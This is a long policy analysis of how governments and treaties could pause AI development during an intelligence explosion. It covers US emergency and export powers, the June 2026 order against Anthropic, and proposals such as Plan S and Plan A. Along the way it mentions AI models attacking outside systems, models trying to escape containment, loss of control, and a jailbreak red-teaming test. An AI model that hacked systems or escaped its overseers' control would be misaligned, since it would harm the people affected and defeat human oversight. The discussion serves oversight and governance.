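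The act also lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security and emergency preparedness, as the Mercatus Center notes. A president could try to fill a developer's chips with urgent work on protecting power grids, leaving no capacity for training. That would stretch a law meant to promote production. The act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September.

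Courts don't always defer to a president in an emergency. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so.

A judge's order could reach much further than any of these laws, covering research, training and chips. A federal court can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. However, the government must show that the company is probably breaking a law, and building something dangerous is not in itself illegal. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, lawyers sued OpenAI under a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. The government could make a similar claim once a model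 had broken into something, but on the Monday in question the model has not done so.

### Nineteen days in June

The Commerce Department used its fastest power on 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

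The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users. It therefore withdrew the models worldwide on the day the letter arrived.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Anthropic thought the concern was about jailbreaks, which it described as minor and common to other companies' models. Its senior technical staff went to Washington to negotiate. In late June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and public access returned the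 next day.

The order shows that a government can take a leading model off the market in hours, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could stop an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models for research, and the licence requirement did not prevent the company from training successors. Withdrawing a model may free chips for research, unless customers switch to the company's older models.

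The ban on foreign employees came closest to interrupting the feedback loop. If a third of a company's researchers were foreign, losing access to its best model would slow their work. But this effect shrinks as AI takes over the research, because the ban doesn't cover AI agents and a handful of American staff could supervise thousands of them. The power is therefore weakest during an intelligence explosion, when a government would most want to use it.

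The ban's legal basis is also doubtful. A lawyer quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* said that export rules "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The department has previously said that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet. Putting the models on the formal control list would have been a more natural route, but the Trump administration had scrapped the relevant category in May 2025.

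### Voluntary review and a moral promise

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to work out the details. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute.

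After June, the Center for American Progress called this arrangement "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. Developers who have just seen the government remove a competitor's best models have a strong reason to cooperate. But the review covers the release of models, not their internal use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its short text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

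- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers work that outsiders cannot see, because its monitoring starts during training. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as dangers but does not mention automated AI research. It sets no threshold for slowing down, and the auditors report to the company's board instead of the government. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later, but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

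Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models attacked outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's board committee might have helped, since it gives worried staff someone above the executives to tell, but the decision would still have been OpenAI's. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

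### Proposals for a power to block

In a policy essay in the summer of 2026, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and called for independent testing of the most powerful ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release, with safeguards against political favouritism. By November he also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use after a risk assessment. This extension matters because an intelligence explosion could be well under way before any model is released.

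His rivals Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also published plans for independent testing and an American-led body, although the three differ on the US government's role, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would have given the government less power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the bill would have let officials block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

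The AI Futures Project would first have officials order every leading developer to temporarily stop improving its models, including unreleased ones, perhaps by devoting all its computing power to outside customers. Officials would then replace this order with the compute shares or waiting periods described earlier. Eventually they would set a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and independent assessors would decide whether each company was below it.

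| Proposal | What the government could stop | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, summer | Release | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Amodei, November | Release, training and internal use | Unacceptable risk after a required assessment |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A particular model | Proof to a court of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Futures Project, first step | All work that makes leading models more capable | A general decision to slow the industry |
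| AI Futures Project, final step | Whatever takes a company over the limit | An assessed risk above, for example, 1% a month |

The standard of proof can decide whether a company has to stop. If officials put the chance of a catastrophe in the next month at 5%, the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month would require the company to stop or reduce the risk. A judge who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would let it continue. Even the 1% limit allows substantial risk, since a company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

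An estimate of 5% would also be very hard to defend in court, because assessors have no accepted way to calculate one. The AI Futures Project concedes that its final step is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than its simpler steps, because risk assessment is subjective. A fixed rule, such as a cap on research compute, gives officials less room to favour anyone.

The AI Futures Project also believes the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. That is logistically plausible, but none of the existing powers clearly authorises it. New legislation looked unlikely in the autumn; Duball reports that Trump still opposed it and Congress was at an impasse.

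### Europe and Britain

The European Commission has a clearer power to remove a model from sale. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

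These powers depend largely on a model being sold in the European market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on sale. If an American developer kept its newest model for internal research, the Commission would therefore have little to withdraw from the market. Even for models on sale, the procedure is better suited to disputes that last months than to those that last days.

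Britain has no AI-specific law that would let ministers stop a developer, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their models. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted ten voluntary principles for responsible development in December, following a meeting with King Charles. The prime minister is also seeking an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

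Britain does, however, have a broad general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make regulations that prohibit specified activities and requisition property if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws are not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. In principle, they could cover training and internal use at Google DeepMind's London offices, though not chips in other countries. Ministers did not use the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably want very strong evidence before using it against a company whose model had not yet hurt anyone.

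### Knowing when to use the power

The June order showed that the government can issue an order quickly, but officials could take much longer to learn that one is necessary, because no one is required to tell them about every alarming result inside a company. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reporting, government power to investigate incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Embedded evaluators could also help if the law required them to report dangerous acceleration directly to officials.

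Someone in government then has to understand the report. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to. Skipping the review saved time, but it also let one department withdraw two of the world's most capable models without formally consulting the rest of the government about whether they were dangerous.

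Speed and secrecy also make a halt easier to abuse. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people therefore suspected the June order of targeting Anthropic, and that the government could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further, treating the order as part of a campaign against companies the administration dislikes.

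That suspicion may be wrong, since the government's fear of foreign military use was not absurd. But it does harm even if it is, because a company that expects officials to use its warnings against it, while leaving its rivals alone, will be slower to report that its own model is improving too fast. An order that applied to every developer above the same threshold would put honest companies at less of a disadvantage.

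Judges could provide a check, but the law behind the June order limits their role. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. To challenge an order in court, a company would have to argue that it violated the Constitution or went beyond the act. Anthropic negotiated instead. A better law could let an order take effect immediately but require a judge to confirm it within, say, a week. A company that is usually only a few months ahead of its rivals could tolerate a mistaken stop of one week.

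Confirming that the company has obeyed is hardest of all. Officials can see within minutes whether the public still has access to a model, but not whether a research team is still using it. OpenAI could obey quickly because it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, but that ability would not prove to outsiders that it had given the command.

An order to shut down a whole data centre is the easiest to verify, because the centre's electricity use would fall sharply. The shutdown would also cut off every hospital and business that relied on the models running there. Under the AI Futures Project's gentler version, customers would keep their service, and the chips that had been used for research would serve them too. Electricity use would then barely change, so officials would need auditors inside the company to confirm that research had stopped.

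## International treaties to pause or prohibit self-improving AI

No government can order another country's developers to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement, which Lifland calls Plan S, is therefore meant to include every country.

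Other proposals would require less of states or leave more unspecified. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has far more supporters than any treaty text, probably because it contains so little that a signer could object to. It calls for a prohibition but sets no limit on training and does not say who would check compliance. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

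*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, targets the feedback loop more directly. It proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. Such a ban would have disrupted little in 2024, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A literal ban would therefore stop ordinary work at the leading companies, and a looser one would have to specify how much AI help is allowed.

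The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow development under a deal between the United States and China. Forethought's proposal for a convention would postpone most decisions until an intelligence explosion began.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would have to join | Who would enforce it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | Large training runs, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No end date; potentially decades |
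| Plan A | AI above a ceiling that rises over time | The United States and China; others would follow their rules | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | Until about 2040 |
| Convention | Frontier development during the negotiations | The United States; other countries could attend if they paused | The American government at first, then whoever the new treaties named | One month, possibly longer |
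| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | Individual countries, then members of a treaty | National regulators, then an international body | 20 years |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

### Plan S: limits on training and chips

Plan S defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits depend on the number of operations:

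| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing and it uses only listed techniques |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The highest of these limits is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as that limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have published many of their weights and cannot take them back. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but before training a model, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to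 do. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. A cluster of 16 could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and continue serving customers with existing models. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

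The draft gives countries 120 days to register all these clusters, but under its own timetable authorities would not find the smallest until the second year. They would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The delay matters because 1,000 hidden chips could reach the banned level in 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

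A training run just above the limit would not produce superintelligence with 2025 methods. The greater danger is a hidden project combining its chips with better methods, so the agreement also restricts research.

### Who decides and who enforces

An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern Plan S by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but those changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

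If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. Under Plan S, each of the two powers would still have its own intelligence agencies and a right to all the technical body's data, so a veto would arouse suspicion.

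A country accused of a violation would have to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls protective action, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could do this to countries that had never joined as well as to each other. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or try to change the government.

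Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. This is more orderly than the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres would still risk nuclear war.

### Why Plan S might last for decades

Plan S has no end date, though its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Even if researchers solved it quickly, leaders would need time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.

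The main objection is that AI could do the safety research and shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable AI would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust systems they did not yet know how to align, or get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. AI agents' recent success on measurable safety failures weakens this reply a little, but people already knew how to score those problems.

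This is a good argument for being able to extend a halt, but it does not show that a halt would need to last decades. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how quickly safety research would progress. They also accept that the agreement might fail, and that leaders might have to choose between abandoning it and letting a covert project build superintelligence first.

They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe one possible route in six stages:

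1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how each side uses its chips.
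4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for the social effects of superintelligence.
6. Developers build superintelligence under continued supervision.

### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

Plan A starts from the worry that a very long halt would collapse. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a detailed scenario of what it thinks should happen. In the project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If they had not acted, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

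Before the pause in Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models in data centres that both countries monitor. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. During the pause, they use the expert-level models for alignment work aimed at making superintelligence safe, with safeguards meant to contain even models that are trying to escape. Plan S differs from Plan A mainly at this stage, because it is meant to stop development before anyone has built expert-level models.

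Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the AI Futures Project does not want to go more slowly. It estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As algorithms and chips improve, dangerous training will also need less equipment and become easier to hide.

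Plan A also requires companies to publish the designs and training methods of their frontier models. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, several companies in several countries would reach similar ability, so no project would build an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, remote kill switches could destroy the computing power added since the deal began. This would partly answer Forethought's objection that stockpiled chips could cause a sudden explosion, if the switches worked and governments were willing to use them.

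*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make chip use visible to both governments but has no procedure for making decisions. The two governments could disagree each time they considered raising the ceiling, since one that was behind might want to wait while one with a promising new model might want to go ahead. Plan S has a simpler answer, because its limits stay in place unless both sides agree to change them.

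Another critic, Friedman, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deal could not work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other's initial count of its chips. Friedman adds that the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. This objection is stronger against starting the deal next year than against the scenario itself, which allows until 2029 to build the systems.

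The length of the pause may be a bigger problem. Computing power would keep growing throughout the five years, so cheating would get results faster each year. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, whether Plan A's pause could last that long depends on cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating and safety commitments that each side can verify. One contributor from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, prefers a version that heavily restricts the chip supply but lets algorithms improve, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

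The AI Futures Project is not firmly committed to Plan A. Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better". The project now thinks it may be wiser to start with American rules and extend them abroad than to begin with the international deal, as the scenario does.

### A month to write the rules

Forethought proposes that the United States promise now to pause for a month once an expert panel declares that an intelligence explosion has begun. During that month, governments would negotiate treaties on AI development and on other problems it might cause, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as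 it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

The pause is short enough for the United States to keep a lead of six to nine months over China. All American companies would stop together, so the much smaller gaps between them would not matter. By then the danger should be easier to see, and AI could help with the drafting.

Forethought acknowledges that the treaties might be as ineffective as the League of Nations, especially if the United States soon became too powerful for anyone to make it comply. It suggests that governments agree beforehand to pause automatically, in case the explosion is too fast for delegates to gather in time. Delegates would also have only a month to negotiate many treaties, and could finish only if governments had written most of the text in advance. Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress that it doesn't plan to pursue.

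### Whether a treaty should ban research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. After three years of such progress, 16 chips could train in 27 days a model as capable as one that now takes them two years and 10²⁴ operations. If research continued unrestricted, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of about seven.

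Plan S would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and chipmaking. Countries would also have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, could continue.

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce this, because developing new ideas does not take many chips. Scher and colleagues answer that the top companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical, and that most would obey the law. Inspectors could interview them and track where they worked. This might stop a large project, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

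AI systems that do research are a more serious problem for the ban, because inspectors cannot find them by checking where people work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training, because running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption was already weak by late 2026. A treaty signed now would also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

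A ban on publishing would face legal challenges in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979, the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works.

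Secrecy could also make AI harder to supervise. When a commenter on Plan A's launch post argued for restricting what AI researchers may tell one another, Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. The commenter pointed out that Google had made later breakthroughs possible by publishing the transformer. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter version if it gained political support and someone found a way to limit the harm. Another participant noted that if only American and Chinese officials knew about a highly efficient algorithm, each government could secretly run it.

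Critics also fear that tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that on the current path, as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency to prevent abuse. Those safeguards are worth having even if the current path is worse, since the surveillance could last for decades.

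### Lessons from arms control

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can inspect each other. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material around the world. Chips suit this kind of control because, like enriched uranium, they are hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

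States have also accepted arms limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 4,000 warheads each. These treaties are useful precedents for a training limit below the current frontier, but governments owned those weapons, while private companies own most AI chips and earn money from them.

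The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Small AI experiments are also hard to detect. A treaty could begin with large data centres and extend to research later, but algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI research, since a small laboratory can work on them and much of the knowledge also has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection supports the provision in Plan S for protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. The programme also shows how long a state can hide a large project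 if inspectors have no right to look. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as when those at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California agreed not to attempt certain dangerous genetic experiments.

Arms control has usually succeeded only in part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty on superintelligence cannot allow such exceptions, because a single failure could kill everyone. Plan S therefore authorises force even against countries that never joined.

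Past agreements also give some support to both plans' views on timing. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, which supports Plan A's reluctance to rely on one agreement for decades. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. START took nine years to negotiate, far longer than the AI Futures Project expects to have, so Lifland wants a pause first and a treaty afterwards.

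### What states have agreed by December 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans or accepted an international limit on AI research or training. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one use of AI and does not slow its development.

The main step in 2026 came during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, when the US and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. Economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

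The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but "super intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China called the talks the "AI Dialogue". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It matches part of the second stage of Plan S but lacks the yearly reports and notice of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two countries next exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the abilities of their internal models. This would help each judge how close the other was to dangerous AI, without requiring either to slow down yet.

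Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's position is compatible with a treaty but does not commit China to one. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would have a practical reason to accept a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The same reasoning makes a deal less attractive to the United States, unless its leaders come to fear losing control of AI more than losing their lead.

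Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, warning that it might soon start improving itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could reach the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. Disclosure and independent checks would also help with a later treaty. But the proposed compact sets no limit on training or automated research, and the G20 would negotiate it in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human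 researchers.

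## Deciding when to resume

Anyone who pauses AI development should decide beforehand what conditions would allow it to resume. Keeping chips out of research costs money every day, so the pressure to resume grows whether or not AI has become safer. If nobody has set those conditions, nobody can show that the pause is ending too early. A pause can also last too long, because a company or country that has fallen behind may want to keep the limits after the danger has passed.

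An exit rule is harder to agree on once the pause has begun, because a country with a promising new algorithm will want an easy test and one with nothing ready will want a hard one. If the pause breaks down over this disagreement, it may have done more harm than good. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can use up political will and the leader's head start while the stock of chips grows, though it considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

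Past treaties offer little guidance on when to resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none of them specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. Their termination provisions mainly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave. Even a treaty with no exit clause can end if all its members consent or, in rare cases, if circumstances change fundamentally. Finke thinks the second condition might be met if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

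### Matching the exit to the danger

Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO countries and China that limits the computing power used to train any one model. The members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Each time they meet an agreed condition, they raise the limit a little.

To choose the conditions, the members have to agree on why they stopped. If they fear losing control of AI, they could wait until researchers can explain everything a capable model does in concepts people understand. They could also require mathematical proof that the model meets its safety requirements, a stricter condition that many developers consider unattainable.

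If the members fear misuse, they could wait for a capable model that well-paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. If they fear mass unemployment or conflict between states, they could require each government to submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI at home and abroad. If they think racing is the underlying problem, they could require a single, globally monitored AI project, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes one of its conditions for ending the halt.

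Finke does not consider any of these technical or political conditions sufficient by itself, but the length of the pause depends on how many of them members require. Suppose there are three conditions, each with an independent 50% chance of being met within five years. If members require all three, there is a 12.5% chance that they can resume within that time. If they require only one, the chance rises to 87.5%, but they will probably resume with the other two dangers unaddressed.

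A condition can also look satisfied when it isn't. Finke describes a test of a model's safeguards in which people spent about 3,000 hours looking for one trick that would produce harmful answers to all ten test questions, and nobody found one. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An exit rule based on the first result would have ended a pause too soon.

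### Five years to write the conditions

Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: how well a condition tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves to governments, how easily others can verify it, and whether it has worked before. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is the only condition that Finke rates highly on the first criterion, but nobody yet knows how to specify how much progress is enough. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't track the danger.

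Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke's proposal follows the example of the ozone agreements. In 1985, governments committed to researching ozone depletion but set no binding limits, and two years later they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose limits on AI at the start and decide only the exit conditions later.

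The weakness of this plan is that the extension also needs agreement. A country eager to resume could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse. Finke suggests that approval from some members might be enough. Alternatively, the limits could continue until the members agreed to relax them, but then a country that never wanted to resume could block everyone else. For a danger such as losing control of AI, continuing the limits is the safer default, because members can correct an overlong pause later.

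Under Finke's plan, a member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. But members would probably use the notice period to prepare their own restarts, and if one important member withdrew, the pause could end for all of them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

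### Six kinds of exit

The table compares the main ways a pause could end. The last column gives the more likely mistake for each, which depends partly on how strict the rule is.

| Exit | Who judges | What counts as evidence | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody, unless the members can vote to extend | The calendar | Resuming too soon |
| Milestone in alignment or interpretability | A panel of independent scientists | Results that other teams can reproduce on the most capable models available | Resuming too late |
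| Security standard | Outside testers, with help from intelligence agencies | Skilled attackers repeatedly fail to steal a model or defeat its safeguards | Resuming too soon |
| Institutional readiness | An inspectorate that answers to all the members | Trained inspectors, emergency plans and a successful trial of the power to stop research | Resuming too late |
| Vote | The members' governments | Whatever persuades them | Too late if resuming needs unanimity; too soon if continuing does |
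| Collapse | The first important member to leave | Its own account of why it left | Resuming too soon |

If developers expect the limits to lapse on a fixed date, they can design their next models and collect training data in advance, so that progress jumps as soon as they do. A date is more useful for forcing a review than for ending a pause automatically.

Scientific milestones are likely to come late because AI researchers disagree about what would make a powerful model safe, and a cautious panel can always ask for another experiment. Governments may also worry about different catastrophes, so they may reject the panel's judgement if it has to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe. Finke suggests that the panel could instead judge solutions to specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. That would make disputes rarer, but if the panel defined the problems as benchmark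 scores to reach, developers could train their models to pass, and work would then be more likely to resume too early than too late.

Passing a security test shows only that the testers failed to break in. A model that is very hard to steal can still be misaligned, so a security standard works better as one of several conditions for resuming. A long period without AI accidents is also weak evidence that resuming is safe, because the pause has kept models below the dangerous level. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

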